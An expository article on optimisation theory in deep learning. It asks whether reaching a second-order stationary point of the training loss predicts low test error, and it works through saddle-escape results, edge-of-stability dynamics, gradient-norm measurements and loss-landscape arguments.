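# Do second-order stationary points of a neural network's training loss predict low test error?

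## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps, usually by some form of gradient descent, so that the network's outputs on a set of examples move closer to the correct answers. The loss measures how far the outputs are from those answers. It is a non-convex function of millions or billions of weights, so an algorithm that steadily reduces it may stop somewhere other than the lowest point.

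Researchers in optimisation theory have proved that simple training algorithms reach second-order stationary points, which are settings of the weights where the training loss is almost flat and does not curve sharply downward in any direction. But people who train networks care about test error, which is how often the trained network is wrong on examples not used in training. The question is whether reaching a second-order stationary point gives any reason to expect low test error.

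### Loss, error and the gap

Write w for the weights and z for one example, say a photograph with its correct label. A loss function L(w; z) gives a number for how badly the network does on z. The training loss, or empirical risk, is the average over the n training examples:

f(w) = (1/n) Σ L(w; zᵢ)

The population loss, or population risk, is the expected loss on a new example from the same source:

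F(w) = E[L(w; z)]

Nobody can compute F exactly, because the source is known only through samples, so practitioners estimate it on a test set kept out of training. The test error is the share of test examples the network gets wrong. The generalisation gap is the difference between performance on the training data and on new data, which for losses is F(w) − f(w).

The loss on new data, F, equals the training loss, f, plus the gap between them. Ordinary training works on f, so a theorem about how far training lowers the loss applies to f but not to the gap. F also covers only new data from the same source as the training data. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) includes a warning that networks which generalise well in this narrow sense can fail dramatically after small changes in the environment. Predicting performance after such changes is a separate and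 harder problem.

Loss also differs from error. The usual loss for classification is the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The error depends only on whether the correct class gets the highest probability. In a problem with two classes, a network that gives the correct class 51% makes no error and has a loss of 0.67. At 1% it makes one error and has a loss of 4.6. At one in a million it still makes one error, but the loss is 13.8.

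In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, for far longer than it needed to fit the training data. The validation set is data held out from training, like a test set, and an epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Epoch | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
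|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2000 | 0.0001 | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4000 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the error fell by more than a quarter. Soudry and colleagues can explain this pattern exactly for a linear classifier on data that a linear boundary separates. After t steps of gradient descent, the weights are roughly log t times a fixed vector. The direction of that vector determines which side of the boundary each example falls on, so the error levels off. The length of the weight vector keeps growing, which makes the classifier more confident in all its predictions, including the wrong ones. The loss on each misclassified example therefore grows like log t. For deep networks, they have the table and a few special cases but no general proof.

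Other groups have also seen accuracy improve while loss on held-out data got worse. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, followed a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test cross-entropy was rising. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) includes a run in which a language model with a billion parameters made 64 passes through the same 1.5 billion tokens. Its validation loss eventually rose, but its scores on multiple-choice benchmarks kept improving. A model answers such a question correctly if it gives the right option a higher probability than the others, and that gap kept widening even as the probability of every option fell, including the right one.

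A theorem that guarantees a small population loss also implies a low test error, but a large population loss does not prove that the classifier is bad. A network that misclassifies an example has given the correct class a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that example is at least ln 2, about 0.69. The error is therefore at most the average loss divided by 0.69. For example, a test loss of 0.07 caps the test error at about 10%. A test loss of 1.18, however, can occur with an error of 8.9%, as the table shows, or with a much higher one.

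### Stationary points and curvature

The gradient ∇f(w) is the vector of first derivatives of the training loss, one for each weight. It points in the direction of steepest increase, and its length ‖∇f(w)‖ is the steepness. The Hessian ∇²f(w) is the matrix of second derivatives. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions, and the smallest of them, λ_min, is the curvature in whichever direction bends most sharply downward (or least sharply upward). For a short step of length s in a direction u of unit length,

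f(w + su) ≈ f(w) + s ∇f(w)·u + ½ s² uᵀ∇²f(w)u

At a stationary point, or critical point, the gradient is zero, so the middle term vanishes and the change in loss nearby depends on curvature. A stationary point is a local minimum if no nearby point has a lower loss, and a global minimum if no point anywhere does. A local minimum is spurious if its loss is higher than that of the global minimum. A strict saddle is a stationary point with at least one negative eigenvalue, so a small step in the corresponding direction lowers the loss. This definition also includes local maxima that curve downward. *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017) likewise uses one name for maxima and saddles, which is reasonable because an algorithm minimising the loss needs to leave both.

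An exact second-order stationary point is a point where the gradient is zero and the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. Every local minimum is a second-order stationary point, and every second-order stationary point is a stationary point (Ahmadi and Zhang, 2020, *Complexity Aspects of Local Minima and Related Notions*). Neither converse is true, as two small polynomials show.

The function x² − y² has gradient (2x, −2y), which is zero at the origin, so the origin is a stationary point. The Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and −2 everywhere. Because one eigenvalue is negative, the origin fails the second-order test. It is a saddle point, and a step along the y-axis in either direction lowers the function.

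Now take x² − y⁴. Its gradient, (2x, −4y³), is again zero at the origin. The eigenvalues of its Hessian are 2 and −12y², which at the origin are 2 and 0. Neither is negative, so the origin meets the second-order condition. But it is not a local minimum, because at (0, y) the function equals −y⁴, which is below zero for any nonzero y, however small. The function decreases so gradually in this direction that its second derivative at the origin is zero.

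*Efficient approaches for escaping higher order saddle points in non-convex optimization* (Anandkumar and Ge, 2016) gives a stricter test that also uses third derivatives, but the origin of x² − y⁴ passes it despite being a saddle. Flat directions like this one also occur in neural networks. Anandkumar and Ge attribute zero eigenvalues there to symmetry, since swapping two neurons leaves the function unchanged, and to having more neurons than the task needs. When a second-order stationary point has a zero eigenvalue, the Hessian alone cannot show whether the point is a saddle or a local minimum.

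### The approximate definition

An algorithm that stops after finitely many steps will not in general land exactly on a stationary point, so the theorems use a tolerance ε. They also need a bound ρ on how fast the Hessian changes: between any two points, the Hessian may differ by at most ρ times the distance. Given such a bound, w is an ε-second-order stationary point if

‖∇f(w)‖ ≤ ε and λ_min(∇²f(w)) ≥ −√(ρε)

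With ρ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the gradient may have length up to 0.01 and the curvature may be as low as −0.1. The square root makes the curvature condition much looser than the gradient condition. Tightening the curvature limit from −0.1 to −0.01 requires ε = 0.0001, which is a hundred times smaller.

Jin and colleagues took this convention from Yurii Nesterov and Boris Polyak's work of 2006; other writers use two unrelated tolerances. They say that the square root reflects the natural relation between gradient and Hessian, and a short calculation bears this out. Suppose the curvature in direction u is −γ, and pick the sign of u so that the gradient does not work against the step. Since the Hessian changes at a rate of at most ρ, the loss after a step of length s is at most

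f(w) − ½γs² + ρs³/6

At s = 2γ/ρ, the guaranteed drop in loss is ⅔γ³/ρ², which equals ⅔√(ε³/ρ) at the threshold γ = √(ρε). Following a slope of ε over a distance of √(ε/ρ) lowers the loss by about √(ε³/ρ), the same up to a constant. The gradient and curvature thresholds therefore correspond to similar possible decreases in loss. In the example with ρ = 1 and ε = 0.01, a point with curvature at the limit of −0.1 still has a step of length 0.2 that lowers the loss by at least about 0.00067.

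The tolerance makes the test accept a whole patch of points around the false minimum of x² − y⁴. In the strip where |y| is at most 1/24, ρ = 1 is a valid bound for this function, and every point of the strip with |x| up to 0.004 passes at ε = 0.01. But the tolerance is useful because exact stationary points need not exist. In the linear setting of Soudry and colleagues, the gradient is never zero, and the training loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit. For any given ε, however, many points in that setting have a gradient smaller than ε.

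The bound ρ on the Hessian's rate of change matters because approximate second-order points can be hard to find without it. In *On the hardness of deterministic second-order optimization of functions with Lipschitz gradients*, Guan and So (2026) considered functions with a bound on the gradient's rate of change but not on the Hessian's. For any deterministic algorithm, they construct such a function of n variables on which n − 3 queries are not enough to find even a loosened kind of approximate second-order point. This worst-case result does not cover randomised algorithms. But networks built from the common ReLU unit, which outputs max(0, x), have kinks in their loss where even the gradient jumps, so the textbook definition applies to them only away from the kinks.

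### Why the theory aims at this target

A second-order stationary point is a compromise between requiring a minimum and requiring only a zero gradient. Finding a global minimum of a general non-convex function is intractable. Even deciding whether a given point is a local minimum is strongly NP-hard for polynomials of degree four and above, as Ahmadi and Zhang report, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. The answer is easy to see for a two-variable polynomial of degree four such as x² − y⁴, but the problem becomes hard with thousands of variables. A point with zero gradient is easy to approach, but it could be a maximum.

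The second-order conditions fall between these. Checking them at a given point takes polynomial time and requires one gradient and one Hessian. Finding an approximate second-order stationary point is also feasible. *Escaping From Saddle Points* (Ge et al., 2015) showed that gradient descent with added noise escapes strict saddles in a polynomial number of steps, and later work cut that number sharply. The approximation is essential because Ahmadi and Zhang also prove that deciding whether a quartic polynomial has an exact second-order stationary point is strongly NP-hard.

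Jin and colleagues give a further reason for the choice. If every saddle is strict, second-order stationary points are exactly the local minima. In several problems of interest, such as matrix completion, all local minima are also global, so finding a second-order stationary point means finding a global minimum. The definition is still in use, and *Finding Stationary Points by Comparisons* (2026) uses it as its target, with the same square root.

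### The argument in three premises

The step from these theorems to hopes about new data is rarely written out in full. Written out, it goes like this:

1. Training reaches a second-order stationary point of the training loss, at least approximately.
2. Second-order stationary points of the training loss have low training loss.
3. Low training loss at such a point means low test error.

If all three claims hold, a trained network makes few mistakes on new examples, partly because of the kind of point at which training stops. The claims need different kinds of evidence. Whether training reaches a second-order stationary point depends on the algorithm and on how smooth the loss is, while how low the loss is there depends on the shape of the surface. The ideal case is a benign landscape, in which every local minimum is global and every other stationary point is a strict saddle. A single high-loss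 point like the origin of x² − y⁴ would rule this out.

The last premise is about data, which the definition of a second-order stationary point does not mention. That definition refers only to the training loss f, and showing that a point also satisfies it for the population loss F requires a separate proof. Ganesh, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Private (Stochastic) Non-Convex Optimization Revisited*, gave such a proof for training methods that protect the privacy of the examples. Earlier work in that area had guarantees only for the training loss. Ganesh and colleagues proved one for each loss, though the tolerance they reached was weaker for the population loss. Their result for F concerns its slope and curvature at the final point, not how low F is there.

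If a two-class network has 5% test error and new examples then come from a source with the two labels swapped, its test error becomes 95%. The training examples and weights are unchanged, so the training loss, its gradient and every eigenvalue of its Hessian stay the same. The swap breaks the assumption that training and test data share a source. The third premise depends on that assumption, and no measurement of the training loss at the final weights can replace it.

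Even when the training and test data come from the same source, low training loss may not predict low test error if the network is overparameterised, meaning it has more weights than it needs to fit the training data. Such a network can have many interpolating solutions, which are settings of the weights that fit every training example exactly, and training loss does not distinguish between them. Researchers have therefore tried to explain low test error through flatness, which is roughly how little the training loss rises when the weights change, and implicit bias, which is a training algorithm's tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others.

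## Whether training ends at a second-order stationary point

Most proofs that training reaches a second-order stationary point are about gradient descent with added noise. Plain gradient descent repeats the step w ← w − η∇f(w), where η is the learning rate. At a saddle the gradient is zero, so the weights stop moving, and near a saddle they move very slowly. A little noise is enough to get them moving again.

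### How noise gets gradient descent past a saddle

On the saddle x² − y², a gradient step with a step size of 0.1 multiplies x by 0.8 and y by 1.2. If y starts at exactly zero, it stays there and the point converges to the saddle at the origin, but if y starts at 0.001, it passes 1 after 38 steps.

The algorithm in *Escaping From Saddle Points* adds a random vector of length one to every gradient estimate. The proof assumes that the loss is bounded, that its gradient and Hessian change at bounded rates, and that the gradient estimates have bounded error. It also assumes a robust form of the strict-saddle property, in which every point has a sizeable gradient, a Hessian with a clearly negative eigenvalue, or a nearby local minimum with upward curvature in all directions. Under these assumptions, the algorithm very probably ends close to a local minimum after a polynomial number of steps.

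Jin and colleagues do without the strict-saddle assumption and add noise only when the gradient is small. They assume that the gradient changes at a rate of at most ℓ, so that no curvature exceeds ℓ, and they also use the bound ρ on the Hessian. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Take gradient steps with η equal to a small constant divided by ℓ.
2. When the gradient is below a threshold proportional to ε, and the last T steps included no noise, save the current weights and jump to a random point in a small ball around them.
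3. Take T more plain gradient steps.
4. If the loss has fallen by less than a set amount since the jump, return the saved weights. Otherwise carry on.

The jump works because gradient descent stays stuck only if it starts from a very thin layer of points in the ball. On x² − y², that layer is a narrow strip around the line y = 0, so a random point will almost certainly miss it.

The set amount and T also explain the running time. Up to logarithmic factors, the set amount is √(ε³/ρ), which is also the size of the drop available at a curvature of −√(ρε), and T is ℓ/√(ρε). Leaving a saddle therefore lowers the loss by about ε²/ℓ per step, and so does an ordinary step with a gradient of length ε. The loss can fall by at most f(w₀) − f*, where w₀ is the starting point and f* is the lowest possible loss. With high probability the algorithm therefore returns an ε-second-order stationary point within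 about

ℓ(f(w₀) − f*)/ε²

steps, times the fourth power of a logarithm that includes the number of weights, d. The earlier bound grew at least as fast as d⁴, which is 10²⁴ for a million weights. With ℓ = 100, a possible drop of 2, ε = 0.01 and a 10% chance of failure, the logarithmic factor for a million weights is about 880,000. That is a huge improvement, but it is still a worst-case bound and no forecast of how long training takes.

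Without noise, the guarantee is much weaker. If plain gradient descent converges from a random start, it converges to a second-order stationary point with probability one, but *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (2017) shows that this can take exponentially many steps. Ordinary training has some noise because it estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. The proof in *Escaping From Saddle Points* also covers this noise if the noise has enough variance in every direction.

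Kontogiannis, Pollatos and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Finding Second-Order Stationary Points* that finding an approximate second-order stationary point is PLS-complete. It is therefore as hard as any problem that can be solved by local improvement, and no harder than finding a point with a small gradient. This is compatible with the bounds above because they are polynomial in 1/ε, while complexity theory measures running time against the number of digits needed to write ε.

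### Gradient norms in real training runs

With η below 1/ℓ, each full-batch step (one that uses the gradient over all the training data) lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇f(w)‖². Since the loss cannot fall below zero, the gradient must eventually become small. *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) tests whether the gradient does become small.

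They trained ResNet101, an image classifier with 101 layers, on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. On the usual schedule, the learning rate starts at 0.1 and falls tenfold every 30 epochs. Within each stretch, the loss levelled off while the gradient's length stayed roughly the same. Constant learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 did not bring the gradient to zero either, and smaller rates gave larger gradients. When they extended the run at 0.01 to 300 epochs, they saw no clear progress after about epoch 50, and the gradient still did not shrink. A small version of the language model Transformer-XL, trained on the Wikipedia text collection WikiText-103, behaved the same way under four learning-rate schedules.

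Sampling error does not explain these gradients. Estimating a gradient from few examples overestimates its length, but on ImageNet the estimate fell from 2.68 with the smallest sample to 0.70 with about 164,000 examples, where it had almost stopped changing. Under the full-batch guarantee, 1,000 steps with η = 0.01 and a gradient of length 0.7 would lower the loss by 2.45, enough to bring it to zero from about 2.4, its value at that check. If the loss stays on a long plateau with such a gradient, the conditions of the guarantee do not hold.

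The exception was CIFAR-10, where the gradient of a ResNet did go to zero. Zhang and colleagues expected this, because a network that fits its training data has a small cross-entropy loss, and a small loss limits the gradient. If the network gives the correct class a probability p, the derivative of that example's loss with respect to the network's outputs has length at most √2(1 − p), which is at most √2 times the loss itself, −ln p. The gradient therefore shrinks along with the loss, as long as the outputs do not change too quickly with the weights. Here the low loss explains the small gradient, so the small gradient is not an independent reason to expect a low loss.

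Even then, the weights do not reach a stationary point if the loss is plain cross-entropy. If the network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying the weights of its last layer by 1.01 increases the correct class's lead over the others on every example. Every loss therefore falls, so the gradient was not zero. With two classes and a lead of m, the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which falls from 0.31 at m = 1 to 0.000045 at m = 10 but is not zero for any finite m. The gradient is also never zero in the linear setting of Soudry and colleagues, because moving from any weights in the direction of a separating vector lowers the loss on every example.

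Weight decay, a penalty on the squared length of the weights, stops them from growing without limit. But many networks also contain normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs to a standard size, and in these networks weight decay can leave the loss with no stationary point to reach. *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent* (Ahn, Zhang and Sra, 2022) gives a short proof. Multiplying the weights ζ in front of a normalisation layer by a positive constant does not change the output, so the gradient of the training loss with respect to ζ is perpendicular to ζ. The gradient of the penalty is parallel to ζ, so the two cannot cancel, and the penalised loss has no stationary point unless ζ is zero. Real networks add a small constant inside the normalisation to avoid dividing by zero. This allows stationary points, but only where the layer's input is about as small as that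 constant and the curvature is very large.

### How large steps keep the weights moving

Take a quadratic f(x) = ½ax², whose curvature is a everywhere. One gradient step gives

x ← x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x

The steps shrink x only if 1 − ηa is between −1 and 1, which requires the curvature a to be between 0 and 2/η. With η = 0.1, the upper limit is 20. At a curvature of 19, each step multiplies x by −0.9, so x changes sign at every step but shrinks toward 0. At a curvature of 21, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps x is 117 times as large as at the start. If a is negative, the factor is larger than 1 and x grows, which is how gradient descent leaves a saddle.

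Ahn and colleagues extend this to general smooth functions. Under mild technical conditions, gradient descent from almost any starting point does not converge to a stationary point whose Hessian has a negative eigenvalue or an eigenvalue above 2/η. So if it converges, it reaches a second-order stationary point that also has no eigenvalue above 2/η, which the definition does not require.

Gradient descent may not converge, however. Zhang and colleagues ran it on 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂, a smooth function with curvature 100 at its minima, which means that steps larger than 0.02 are too large for it to settle at one. It settled at a minimum with a step size of η = 0.01, but with η = 0.04 it kept jumping among a few points. The loss kept changing from step to step, but its running average levelled off. The average gradient norm also levelled off, at a value above zero, since the jumping would have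 stopped if the gradient had reached zero.

Zhang and colleagues describe convergence through the distribution of the weights over time. If this distribution is an invariant measure, meaning that one more training step leaves it unchanged, the average loss stays the same even though the weights keep moving. Batch noise can sustain such a distribution. On average, a step lowers the loss by η‖∇f‖² because it follows the gradient, and raises it by about ½η²LG² because of curvature, where η is the learning rate, L is the curvature along the step and G² is the mean squared length of the noisy gradient. The loss levels off when the two are equal, at ‖∇f‖² ≈ ½ηLG² rather than at zero. Zhang and colleagues propose the same relation up to a constant, and call their argument heuristic.

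They prove a weaker result. For fully connected networks with weight decay and small enough initial weights, the average change in loss over n steps shrinks roughly like 1/√n. Most of the proof shows that the weights stay in a bounded region. The rest is mostly simple arithmetic, because the changes add up to the last loss minus the first, and dividing this bounded difference by n makes it small. A loss that swung up and down forever would also satisfy the theorem. Zhang and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't establish whether the weights are optimal or how well the network generalises.

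### The edge of stability

The weights can fail to settle even without batch noise. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks with full-batch gradient descent and tracked their sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the training-loss Hessian. Sharpness tended to rise while it was below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. In a VGG network (an older type of image classifier) trained on CIFAR-10 with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping that network's sharpness below 2/η throughout training would require a learning rate under 0.0009.

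At ordinary learning rates η, the sharpness reaches 2/η and the weights begin to oscillate along the sharpest direction, as they would on a quadratic, but they do not diverge. The sharpness then hovers at or just above 2/η, and the loss goes up and down over short periods while falling over long ones. This regime is called the edge of stability. When Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness immediately began rising again and stopped at the new limit of 300, so the higher learning rate had been limiting it. With cross-entropy, the sharpness usually drops near the end of training, because the curvature of the loss falls as the correct classes' margins grow.

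A quadratic approximation cannot explain why the swings stay bounded, because its curvature never changes. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, build on an explanation that uses third derivatives. Let S(w) be the sharpness and u the sharpest direction, and suppose the weights are a distance x along u from their average position w̄. Then

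∇f(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇f(w̄) + xS(w̄)u + ½x²∇S(w̄)

As the weights swing back and forth, x alternates in sign, so the middle term averages out. The last term remains because x² is never negative. On average, each step therefore moves the weights toward lower sharpness as well as lower loss, and larger swings strengthen this effect. Once the sharpness falls below 2/η, the swings shrink and the sharpness starts to rise again.

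The central flow is an equation for the path that remains after averaging out the swings. When one eigenvalue is at the limit, it is

dw/dt = −η[∇f(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

Here σ² is the average of x², and its value is the only one that keeps the sharpness at 2/η. This amounts to removing the component of ∇f along ∇S. The flow can therefore stop where ∇f is not zero, if every small move that lowers the loss would also raise the sharpness. Such a point is stationary only under the constraint that the sharpness not exceed 2/η.

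The central flow closely predicted the long-term path of full-batch training in a range of networks, although its derivation was informal. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the flow by perturbation methods, and *Edge Flow* (2026) gives a related equation that also reproduces the rises and falls in sharpness. Cohen and colleagues found that with small batches, the sharpness does not level off at any fixed value.

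### Measurements on language models

Language models are usually trained on most of their text only once or a few times and do not fit it exactly, so they resemble the ImageNet runs more than the CIFAR-10 one. Their gradients can even grow late in training. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) shows the gradient norm of a 120-million-parameter model more than doubling towards the end. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that gradient norms rose for most training algorithms when the learning rate declined on a cosine or linear schedule. The norms were flatter when the learning rate stayed constant until the last fifth of training.

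This growth does not mean that the model is moving away from a good solution, because in a layer followed by normalisation, halving the weights doubles the gradient without changing the output. Weight decay controls the ratio of gradient norm to weight norm in such layers, and changing the learning rate changes that ratio. In *ScheduleFree+* (2026), the gradient norm more than doubled in a run with weight decay of 0.05 and was steadier in one with 0.002. The size of the gradient at the end of such a run therefore depends partly on weight decay and the learning rate, and an ε chosen without regard to them means little.

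Curvature also keeps changing during training. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) studies saved checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model with seven billion parameters. It defines critical sharpness as 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which the next update would raise the loss. Critical sharpness fell early in the 4-trillion-token pretraining run, then rose through the rest of it and a further stage of 50 billion tokens. The rise is consistent with the edge of stability, since the limit 2/η increases as the learning rate η falls. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that language-model training typically happens at a stochastic edge of stability, whose form depends on the batch size.

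The most direct evidence on the second-order condition comes from *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026), which measured the Hessian of the population loss during pretraining and found negative eigenvalues throughout. The exact condition therefore fails, because it allows no negative eigenvalues. They were small compared with the largest positive eigenvalue, but on a quadratic any negative curvature eventually drives the weights away, whatever the learning rate. The approximate condition might still hold, because it allows eigenvalues down to −√(ρε), and the ratio of the negative eigenvalues to the largest positive one isn't enough to determine whether they are within that limit.

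*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) reports extremely large negative eigenvalues for OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters. This is weaker evidence about where training ended, because the eigenvalues were measured on WikiText-2, a small public collection of Wikipedia text, rather than on the model's training data, which are not public. The paper presents the result as only indicative.

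### What is left of the premise

A theory of test performance can apply even if the weights never settle. One standard approach is algorithmic stability. An algorithm is stable if replacing one training example and retraining changes the loss on any given example by at most a small amount β. Stability limits the generalisation gap because a training example and a new one from the same source are interchangeable before training. However, the usual definition compares two final networks, so it assumes training has an endpoint.

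Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022), in *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*, compare time averages of the loss instead. They assume that these averages converge even if the weights do not. When the weights do converge, their definition of stability reduces to the usual one. They prove that this stability is related to generalisation, and in their experiments networks that trained more stably also generalised better. Their theory depends on how the whole training process responds to a change in the data, which cannot be determined from the gradient and Hessian at one setting of the weights.

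Certain algorithms therefore reach a second-order stationary point under smoothness assumptions, and networks that fit their training data come close to one because their low loss makes the gradient small. This does not describe large runs well when they leave the data partly unfitted. For those runs, only a weaker claim holds, that strict saddles seldom stop training permanently and that the loss levels off at a value that depends on the step size. To apply to the weights such a run produces, a theorem about the loss at exact second-order stationary points would have to be extended to points with a sizeable gradient and some negative curvature.

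## Whether second-order stationary points have low loss

The second premise is that the training loss is low at any second-order stationary point that training reaches. This can be false even for a network with a single weight. Ding, Li and Sun (2019), in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, give the example of one ReLU unit with the loss (1 − max(0, w))². The loss is zero at w = 1. At any negative w, the unit outputs 0 and the loss stays at 1 under small changes in w, so the gradient and the second derivative are both zero. Every negative w is therefore a second-order stationary point and a spurious local minimum.

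Nobody disputes examples like this, but researchers have argued that large networks have no bad local minima, or so few that training is very unlikely to end at one.

### The argument from random functions

The early case that second-order stationary points have low loss came from physics. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, drew on a calculation by Bray and Dean about random Gaussian functions of N variables. The index of a stationary point is the fraction of its Hessian eigenvalues that are negative. When N is large, nearly all stationary points of such a function lie close to a single curve on which the index rises with the function's value. A local minimum has index zero, so its value is almost always close to that of the global minimum.

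A crude version of the argument treats the sign of each eigenvalue as a coin toss. With 100 variables, the chance that all the eigenvalues are positive is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. In Bray and Dean's calculation, the eigenvalues instead follow a semicircular distribution that shifts to the right as the height falls. It shifts far enough for every eigenvalue to be positive only near the lowest heights.

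A neural network's loss is not a random Gaussian function, so Dauphin and colleagues looked for the same curve in small networks. They shrank the images of CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to 10 × 10 pixels. They searched for stationary points with Newton's method, which converges to saddles as well as minima. On MNIST they ran 200 searches, half from points near the path of a training run and half from random weights. The points they found lay along a rising curve, with a higher index at higher error. They concluded that local minima with high error are exponentially rare in high dimensions, and that saddles are the real obstacle to training.

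Methods that search for stationary points can stop at points that are not stationary. In *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020) point out that these methods in effect try to minimise ½‖∇f‖², whose gradient is the Hessian times ∇f. This product is zero at stationary points, but also wherever a nonzero ∇f lies in the kernel of the Hessian, the set of directions that the Hessian maps to zero. Frye and colleagues call such places gradient-flat.

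One of their examples, with its second variable left out, is ¼x⁴ − 3x² + 9x. Its slope is x³ − 6x + 9, which is zero only at x = −3. At x = √2 the second derivative is zero and the slope is 3.3, lower than at any point nearby. A search that keeps reducing the slope can settle there, even though decreasing x would still lower the function.

To find out how often this happens in networks, Frye and colleagues ran 100 searches on a small autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, using MNIST images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. After 500 iterations, 14 searches had ended at a likely stationary point, 28 had ended in a gradient-flat region, and 58 had reached neither. Yet when they plotted loss against index for the most gradient-flat point of each search, they got much the same curve as Dauphin and colleagues. The likely stationary points did not fit this curve, because they had a low index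 but the same loss as a network with all its weights set to zero.

Points that are not stationary also produce a rising curve, so the curve is weak evidence about stationary points. It is harder to say whether this explains the original result, because Dauphin and colleagues did not report how small a gradient they required, and Frye and colleagues could not repeat the experiment exactly. Frye and colleagues claim only to have called the hypothesis's numerical support into question, not to have refuted the hypothesis.

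### The spin-glass model

Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2015), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, tried to supply the missing link between networks and random functions. The output of a ReLU network is a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes its input times the product of the weights along it, provided that every unit on the path is switched on. Choromanska and colleagues then made several assumptions:

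- The inputs on different paths are independent normal variables, although in a real network all paths from one pixel carry the same value.
- Every path is switched on with the same probability, whatever the input.
- Many weights are redundant, and the distinct ones occur about equally often in every combination.
- The squares of the weights add up to a fixed total.

With H layers of weights and Λ distinct weights, the loss becomes, up to constants,

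L(w) = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) Σ X_{i₁…i_H} w_{i₁} ⋯ w_{i_H}

where the X are independent normal variables. Physicists know this as the energy of a spherical spin glass, a model of a magnet with irregularly aligned spins, and they had already proved a good deal about it. As Λ grows, the stationary points with only a few negative eigenvalues all fall in a band that starts at the global minimum and ends at −2Λ√((H−1)/H). A stationary point above the band almost certainly has many directions of negative curvature.

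Choromanska and colleagues themselves call the assumptions possibly unrealistic. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, raises a more damaging problem, that the correct labels have dropped out of the loss. In one of the two losses in the derivation, the label becomes part of a constant, and in the other it disappears because the random output is symmetric around zero. The loss surface is therefore the same for correct labels as for shuffled ones, so even if the model explains training, it cannot explain why a network does well on new data.

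The experiments are independent evidence, however. Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with one hidden layer at each of five widths, from 25 to 500 units, on a 10 × 10 version of MNIST. Test losses were closer together among wider networks. For widths up to 100, they also computed the Hessian at each solution, treating eigenvalues with magnitude below 0.001 as zero. Every solution was either a minimum or a saddle with only around 1% of its directions curving downward. These points came from ordinary training rather than a Newton search, so the objection about gradient-flat regions does not apply to them. But the sample contains only points where training ended, so it would not include a bad minimum that training rarely reaches.

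Choromanska and colleagues also tested whether solutions with lower training loss had lower test loss. The correlation between the two was 0.76 at 25 hidden units, 0.60 at 100 and 0.41 at 500. The square of the correlation, which is the share of variation in test loss associated with training loss, therefore fell from 58% to 17%. Part of the drop may reflect the narrower spread of training losses, because small differences in training loss are less useful for prediction. Even so, training loss was a poor guide to which of the widest networks would do best on new digits. Choromanska and colleagues concluded that searching for the global minimum is of limited use.

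### Linear networks and flat saddles

Some proofs about simplified networks do not rely on an analogy with physics. A deep linear network has several layers but no ReLU or other non-linear step, so its output is the input multiplied by one weight matrix after another. It can represent only linear functions, but its loss is non-convex in the weights. For the squared loss and under mild conditions on the data, Kawaguchi proved that every local minimum is global and every other stationary point is a saddle, at any depth and width. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extends the result on local minima to any convex, differentiable loss, with some restrictions on the network.

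This falls short of what the premise needs, because some of the saddles are not strict. Kawaguchi showed that with one hidden layer every saddle has a direction of negative curvature, but that with two or more some saddles have none. The smallest case shows why. A linear network with one unit per layer and no hidden layers beyond the first has two weights, and if it should output 1 on input 1 its loss is ½(ab − 1)². At a = b = 0 the Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the origin is a strict saddle. With another layer the loss is

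½(abc − 1)²

and now every second derivative at the origin is zero, because each one still contains at least one of the weights as a factor. Like the origin of x² − y⁴, this one passes the second-order test without being a local minimum. Its loss is ½, when the lowest possible loss is 0.

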